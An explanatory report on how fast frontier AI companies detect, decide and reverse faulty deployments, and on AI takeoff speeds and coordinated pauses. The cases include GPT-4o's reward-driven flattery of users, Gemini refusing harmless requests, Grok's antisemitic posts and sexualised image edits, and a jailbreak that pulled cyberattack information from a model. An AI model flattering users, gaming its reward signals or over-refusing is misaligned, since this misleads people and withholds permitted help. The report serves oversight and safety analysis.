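# How quickly frontier AI developers can coordinate, pause or roll back deployments

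## What is an AI takeoff, and what would developers need time to do?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human-level ability to AI far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide readership, considered everything from minutes to centuries. The length matters because people may need to intervene during the takeoff, for instance to withdraw a faulty model or to delay building the next one until they understand the one they have. Most of that work would fall to frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Whether they could act in time depends partly on how fast a problem grows, and on how fast one company, or several competing companies, can notice it, decide what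 to do and carry out the decision.

### How a model gets from training to its users

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the model for good answers, penalise it for bad ones and run tests, repeating the process until they are satisfied with the results. Building a leading system from scratch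 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The developer loads copies onto servers in data centres. Customers send questions to these servers over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the servers. The developer can recall a model only because customers don't have a copy of the weights, so it can cut their connection or send their questions to a different set of weights. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those open-weight models.

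After releasing a model, developers watch how people use it and keep adjusting it with further training, which is far cheaper than repeating pre-training. They also change the software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat window. A developer can therefore sometimes fix a problem by changing a filter, without changing the model's weights. Frequent updates can help or hinder a quick response, because each one can introduce a fault but also leaves an earlier version that the developer can restore.

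Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally to customers and the public or internally to the developer's own staff and systems. Internal deployment usually comes first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released externally. Developers have an incentive to deploy internally because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that does part of a researcher's job helps to build the next model.

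A model used inside the company often has fewer restraints than the version customers see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff may use a "helpful-only" variant, which complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal use lacks the warnings an external product generates through user complaints, outside research and press coverage. A fault that thousands of customers would report within a day could go unnoticed for much longer if only a few busy engineers can see it. Internal systems can also change continuously, with no numbered releases, so it may be unclear which earlier version is safe.

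### Rollback, withdrawal, pause and pacing

Rollback and withdrawal are two of the options for a developer worried about a model it has deployed. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. A withdrawal removes the model from use without necessarily restoring an earlier one. For example, a company might withdraw a new model because it is too useful to hackers, even if customers then have nothing comparable to use.

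A pause temporarily stops specified training, research or deployment. A developer halfway through a three-month training run might halt it for six weeks while researchers work out why the model has begun to cheat on its tests. If its main rivals halt their runs for the same six weeks, the pause is coordinated.

Pacing is a milder measure that deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. For example, a company that could begin its next large training run in January might wait until April so that outside evaluators can finish with the current model, and continue smaller runs in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and third parties confirm that they have done so. He says it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

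Rollback and withdrawal apply to a model already in use, while pausing and pacing mostly apply to future models. A company can be very fast at rolling back or withdrawing a model and still be very bad at pausing or pacing future ones.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses how fast an AI takeoff might be. He says it begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity. He separates when a takeoff will start from how fast it will be, so someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last only a few hours.

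A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give political processes time to adapt. People could try one approach and, if it failed, try another. Universities could train new kinds of experts, and groups who were losing out could organise. Governments that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom adds that most preparations made before the takeoff began would become obsolete as better solutions emerged.

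A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days. People would have almost no chance to deliberate, and it could be over before anyone noticed anything odd, so the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. At the slower end of this range, they might still have time for an action that was elementary or planned in advance, which Bostrom compares to opening the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

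Bostrom's account of a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, is the most useful of the three for judging companies. People would have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test alternatives or solve hard coordination problems. They could apply existing political systems and security arrangements but could not build new ones. The early stages might also be known only to a small group of insiders, which would leave everybody else less time.

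| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do, in Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Experiment, train experts, negotiate and enforce treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and tools to the new problem |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on earlier preparations, perhaps trigger a planned action |

Bostrom sorts the scenarios by steepness but describes each by what people could still get done during it. The two are linked because a machine's progress may accelerate, while a treaty takes roughly as long to negotiate as it ever did. The boundaries between the labels are loose, so it is safer to give a takeoff's duration. A takeoff lasting weeks falls between fast and moderate in chapter 4 but counts as fast in chapter 5, and later writers have called a takeoff of a few years anything from slow to fast.

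The speed could also change partway. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each improvement helps it make the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The equation behind the illustration gives about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months for the three doublings after that. If a company always needed three months to respond, its model's capability would less than double in that time just after the crossover, but would more than double a year later. Bostrom offers this growth pattern only as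 an illustration, and real progress would run into physical limits.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable but could not exclude it, and he conceded that change on that scale has no historical precedent at the faster speeds. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills that no single improvement would raise together, so one project would be unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably makes it advance faster, which weakens the argument that more effort would speed up progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stall machines as well as humans.

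The first part of Bostrom's mechanism now looks less speculative. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. This is evidence that the feedback has begun, but it doesn't establish how fast progress will become. Forecasts of that still differ widely, and progress could still hit the wall Bengio described.

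### Adding up the response time

Bostrom's categories describe how much time people would have. To compare that with how much they would need, it helps to split a response into parts:

response time = detection + decision + execution (+ agreement, where rivals must act too)

Detection lasts from the start of the problem, which may be well before anybody looks at it, until someone in the company understands that there is a problem. Decision lasts until a person with the authority chooses a remedy. Execution lasts until the remedy takes effect. Agreement is the extra time rivals need to settle on acting together. The response time is the total of these four stages. A response succeeds only if this total is shorter than the response window, which is the time from the start of the problem to the point after which the remedy no longer works.

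A hypothetical case illustrates the sum. A developer updates its coding assistant at midnight, and in a small share of sessions the new version copies customers' passwords into files that anyone on the internet can read. Suppose criminals would need 60 hours to find the files and exploit them on a large scale. The remedy is to restore the old version and cancel the exposed passwords.

If customers complain and engineers trace the cause within 30 hours, managers take 10 hours to decide and the fix takes 4, the company responds in 44 hours, which is in time. If only the company's own staff use the assistant, there are no customers to complain, so detection takes 52 hours, the total rises to 66 and the response comes too late. Even an instant off switch would not help, because detection and the decision alone would take 62 hours.

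In a third version, two rivals have bought the same flawed training data, so their assistants leak passwords too. Each company fears losing customers and will roll back only if the others do. They spend 48 hours agreeing to roll back, on top of the original 44 hours.

| Invented case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Agreement | Total | Within 60 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model | 30 | 10 | 4 | none | 44 | Yes |
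| Only staff use the model | 52 | 10 | 4 | none | 66 | No |
| Three rivals must act together | 30 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 92 | No |
| The same rivals, with a plan agreed beforehand | 30 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 38 | Yes |

The last row expresses Bostrom's point about preparation in terms of hours. Rivals who have already agreed on what will trigger a joint rollback don't have to spend time arguing about it when they need to act.

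This sum is a simplification because stages can overlap. A cautious company, for example, may pull a model first and investigate afterwards. The window is even harder to estimate, because people in the middle of an incident seldom know how long they have. If someone outside the company has to act, they also need to hear about the problem first. Kwon and Casper list a 15-day limit for reporting incidents under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and a 72-hour limit under New York's RAISE Act. A fast takeoff could be over before either deadline.

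### Switching off a model and slowing an industry

How fast a company can switch off a model depends mostly on execution, because one organisation owns the weights, runs or rents the servers and employs someone who can give the order. Even a very fast shutdown is little evidence of how fast AI development as a whole can slow. The company may keep using the withdrawn model internally and training its successor, and its competitors do not have to do anything.

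How fast the industry can slow down depends partly on how long companies take to agree, and they have a conflict of interest. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. Support for slowing down can spread quickly, but endorsing a slower pace does not commit a company to a date or a limit. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026.

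Amodei also separates the steps in his plan that one company can take alone from those that need others. Anthropic could commit by itself to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. Common limits on the rate of progress would require the participation of the other companies in democratic countries. They would also need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. A worldwide arrangement would require authoritarian governments to take part as well, and some way to check that they comply.

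Whether one company's own response or coordination between companies matters more depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom observed that rivals in strategically important technologies have typically trailed the leader by a few months to a few years. If a takeoff lasted only days, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had begun, so its own response would be the one that mattered. If it lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time, and one company's restraint would achieve little without the others. If it lasted months or a few years, about as long as the usual lag, other projects might or might not go through it at the same time as the leader, and the leader could not count on knowing whether they were.

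## How quickly have companies reversed their own changes?

A company can undo a change to its own product without its rivals' agreement, so its response time depends only on how quickly it detects the problem, decides to act and carries out the reversal. In the best-documented case, in April 2025, OpenAI took about five days to reverse an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it praised and agreed with people whether or not this was warranted. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

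### OpenAI's five days in April 2025

OpenAI began sending the update to users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle and made little effort to announce it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already complaining that the new version, though better in intelligence and personality, still "glazes too much" (slang for flattering), and he promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

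Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT's replies. When one person said they felt like both a god and a prophet, ChatGPT replied that this was "incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). When another proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke product, it called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI monitored usage and feedback during those two days, and by Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

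Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The prompt is ordinary text, so it can be changed quickly, and OpenAI hoped the edit would remove much of the harm while engineers prepared a better fix. The edit could not remove the cause because, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out, training had put the flattery into the model's weights. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, called system prompts too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

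OpenAI began rolling GPT-4o back to its previous version on Monday, April 28, 2025. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). By late Tuesday everyone was on the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI says the rollback took around 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

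OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the rollout began. It then took a few hours to decide on the prompt change and up to a day to decide on the rollback. Execution took about another day. These figures are rough because OpenAI mostly gave days, not clock times. If Altman already understood the problem when he made his remark, detection took a day or two and the decision took longer.

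OpenAI took five days to undo one bad update, but a longer count is also defensible because the underlying problem was older than the update and remained after the rollback. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The Decoder later reported that the version OpenAI restored in April dated from March and also had sycophancy problems.

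### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each combined many small training changes that staff had often tested separately. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts affects how the model behaves.

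The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that someone asks a model for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.0. Training would then make the model more flattering, even though nobody intended that.

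OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. The model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the evaluations that decided a launch measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers win such comparisons because people enjoy an occasional compliment and only come to hate flattery when every answer contains it. If she is right, a short test would end before users tired of the flattery.

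Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with its numbers over their impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the candidate, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and had advised against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it anyway because its users came back more often. In both accounts, staff had concerns before the public complained, so better detection would not have helped much unless someone had acted on it. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought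 the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on "vibe checks".

In response, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and let volunteers try some models early. If these rules had applied in April, the testers' unease might have stopped the update before it needed to be rolled back.

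### Other quick reversals

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). Researchers and journalists soon got the chatbot to become "emotional" or reveal internal information, and ten days later, on February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 questions in a row and 50 a day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the underlying model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

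Microsoft restricted the product rather than rolling it back, keeping it running but cutting off the conditions in which it misbehaved. This caused little disruption, since most people found their answer within five turns. The limits were also easy to adjust, and the company raised them to 6 and 60 the following week, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

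Google took a similarly narrow step in 2024, when it restricted the Gemini app's image generator but left the rest of Gemini running. The app had gained the generator in early February, and later that month pictures that inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical scenes spread widely online. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on February 22, within days of the images going viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

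Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also grown more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Google responded about three weeks after launch, and nearly all of that time passed before the public outcry. The real delay may have been a little shorter, because part of the fault developed gradually. Switching the feature off was much easier than repairing it, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before its return.

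The fastest response came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok publicly answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update accidentally restored some old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and another not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the next morning and disabled the public replies at about 3 pm, 16 hours after the update. If "morning" means between 6 am and noon, staff took 7 to 13 hours to detect the problem and the remaining 3 to 9 to decide on a response and carry it out.

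Even that shutdown was partial, since people could still talk to Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI saved a good deal of time by stopping the replies before investigating the cause. To find it, engineers then ran ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of a system to see which part matters. xAI published its explanation well after it stopped the replies, late on Friday, July 11.

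When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. Many users were upset because they preferred GPT-4o's manner or had built their work around it. At about noon Pacific time on August 8, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users had it in their menu by default (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI therefore took about a day to notice the problem and decide to restore the model, and at most four more days to do it.

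Restoring GPT-4o was quick partly because OpenAI still served it to software developers. The episode also suggests that public pressure may not always make companies safer. Complaints had led OpenAI to remove a flattering version of the model in April, but in August they led it to restore GPT-4o a few days after it had written that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI did not permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, by which time 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

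### Faults that were hard to see

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took much longer to fix a routing error that summer. On August 5, 2025, the error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work among servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*).

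Two more faults had appeared by then, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. The company opened an incident only in the first week of September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and the correction reached every platform by September 18.

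Detecting the problem took almost all of the first 30 days. Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to find examples. A bug that misroutes 0.8% of requests could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that 2% of answers are normally bad, and that a tenth of the misrouted requests produce an extra bad answer. The share of bad answers then rises from 2% to 2.08%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation.

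Some of the delay was probably avoidable. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the commenter Mike Hearn said there appeared to be no unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that customers use.

About six months later it had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes in spring 2026, and the delay had a different cause each time:

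- On March 4 Anthropic made the model think less by default, to shorten waiting times. Users soon said that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default on April 7, after 34 days. Most of this was decision time, because the company had made the change on purpose and had to be persuaded that it was a bad trade.
- On March 26 a bug began deleting the model's record of its own earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the repair came on April 10, after 15 days.
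- On April 16 an instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at coding. A wider set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, after 4 days.

Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code throughout but missed these faults, partly because many of them had different builds from the public one (InfoQ, 2026). Stella Laurenzo, a user outside the company, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had started editing code straight away instead of researching the problem first. Anthropic said users who sent in specific examples had made the fixes possible.

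### A fault that everyone could see

Users of X had discovered by January 2026 that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images in public, including some of children, so poor detection can't explain what happened. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh watched the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in a day. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

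On January 9, after the abuse had been going on publicly for at least a week, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. But the restriction only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok. TechSpot (2026) found that they could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, in its app and in the separate Grok app. Ashley St. Clair, one of the victims, said that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid subscriptions.

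Indonesia then blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so on January 11. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. Later that day, X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The reversal took at least 12 days in total, and the block did not affect images that people had already copied.

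Six months earlier, xAI had silenced Grok's account within 16 hours. It could presumably have switched off image editing just as fast while it worked on a better filter, as Google had done with Gemini. The main difference seems to have been that xAI was less willing to act. In Oh's sample, 85% of the images Grok generated were sexualised, so removing that content meant removing most of what people used the feature for. This doesn't prove that xAI delayed for commercial reasons, though St. Clair called the paywall "a money grab".

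### Comparing the times

The time for each case in the table runs from the start of the fault or unwelcome change to the first remedy that largely dealt with it. "Unclear" marks stages with no separate times.

| Case | Start | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's long chats | Feb 7, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 10 days |
| Gemini's images of people | Early Feb 2024 | Over 2 weeks | A few days, with execution | See decision | About 3 weeks |
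| GPT-4o's flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | 3 days | Up to 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Jul 7, 2025 | 7–13 hours | 3–9 hours, with execution | See decision | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's removal | Aug 7, 2025 | 1 day, with decision | See detection | Up to 4 days | Up to 5 days |
| Claude's routing error | Aug 5, 2025 | About 4 weeks | A few days at most, with execution | See decision | 30 days (44 to reach all platforms) |
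| Grok's sexualised images | By Jan 2, 2026 | A few days at most | About 12 days, less detection | Unclear | At least 12 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug | Mar 26, 2026 | Over 1 week | Unclear | Unclear | 15 days |

Carrying out the reversal was rarely the slowest step. OpenAI could replace the default model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day while taking care not to break anything. Detecting the problem took longest for Gemini and Claude, while deciding to act took longest for Grok's images. A faster way to reverse changes would have saved hours in cases where the company lost days or weeks.

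An average of these totals would mean little. There are only eight cases, and they are on the public record because someone noticed the fault. The sample leaves out faults that companies have not yet detected, which makes detection look faster than it is. It also leaves out faults that companies fixed without telling anyone, which could bias the average in either direction.

Companies acted quickly when the fault was obvious and easy to fix. A single screenshot was enough to show that Grok was praising Hitler or that ChatGPT was applauding a ridiculous business plan. The companies were embarrassed, had little to gain by waiting, and could restore an earlier version or switch off one feature. When the fault was hard to detect, as at Anthropic, or when many users wanted the behaviour, as with Grok's image editing, the response took weeks or needed the threat of a ban.

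In April 2025, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, said people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was so bad at it. He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. A model that told users what they wanted to hear without sounding absurd would produce no funny screenshots and would do very well in A/B tests. The five days OpenAI took with GPT-4o are therefore not much of a guide to how long it would take to catch such a model.

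The same goes for internal models, which lack the outside complaints that exposed most of these faults. Anthropic's staff missed faults in a tool they used regularly, which is a bad sign, although this was partly because their build differed from the public one. The company has promised to have more staff use the public version.

AI may speed up some of this work. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code containing the memory bug, along with the related code it needed for context, the model found the bug, which its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This was one test, on a change that engineers already knew was faulty, but human reviewers, automated reviews and several rounds of testing had all missed the bug.

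## How quickly has a government order taken a model offline?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline within five hours of receiving the order, but the two sides needed another 18 days to settle the terms of the models' return. Companies had previously chosen when to reverse a faulty update, but the government made this decision, and Anthropic disagreed with it.

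### From launch to shutdown

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic considered an earlier version too dangerous for general release, so in April it gave that version only to selected organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in important software under a programme named Project Glasswing. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners.

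Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and obtained information about cyberattacks that Fable should have withheld. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and later that day he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) suggests that this was less of an accident, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback on the model. If the warning reached officials by luck, it could easily have taken much longer.

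By Friday morning Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials were meeting to discuss the model. The administration told Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he argued that the problem was too narrow to justify that. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm.

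Many reports said Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. The figure comes from one unnamed source familiar with the company, quoted two days later in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic did not mention it in its statement that evening or in the timeline it published on June 30. The figure also refers to an ultimatum that came before the letter, so it does not measure how long the shutdown took. If the full 90 minutes ran out before the letter arrived, the ultimatum came no later than about 3:50 pm.

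The same source said the government had given no earlier warning of a national security threat. But officials told Politico that they had spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. The 90 minutes may have come at the end of a longer argument, but the two accounts conflict on when the company first knew how serious the government was.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

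Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Changing export rules normally means publishing a proposal and waiting for public comments, but an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government also saved time on review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

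The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian in Chicago on a work visa as well as one in Toronto, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

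Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even asking every account holder for a passport might not have been enough, because many companies build Claude into their own tools, which can pass on requests from foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the law firm's clients of this risk. Facing possible civil and criminal penalties, Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone and left its others running.

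The government may well have wanted that result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials were trying to stop Fable's release to anyone, American or not, and used export controls because those were available. Some evidence supports this, as officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, and one told Axios that it had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks.

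The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated use of an AI model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

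Commerce could reply that access to Claude provides more than answers, because foreign companies can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on many of its replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unconvincing, because the bureau's own rules do not count potential access alone as a release of the technology. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

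None of these doubts delayed the shutdown, because Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. If Anthropic had kept the models running while it challenged the order in court, the shutdown could have taken weeks.

### The argument over the evidence

Officials had reason to worry about a way past the model's safeguards, because Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model was too dangerous for the public without them. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak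 or withdraw the model.

Officials had also stopped trusting the company. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The government may therefore have acted quickly on June 12 partly because some officials had already made up their minds.

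Anthropic objected to the evidence and the process, saying that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, hardly anyone could release a new one. It added that US and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

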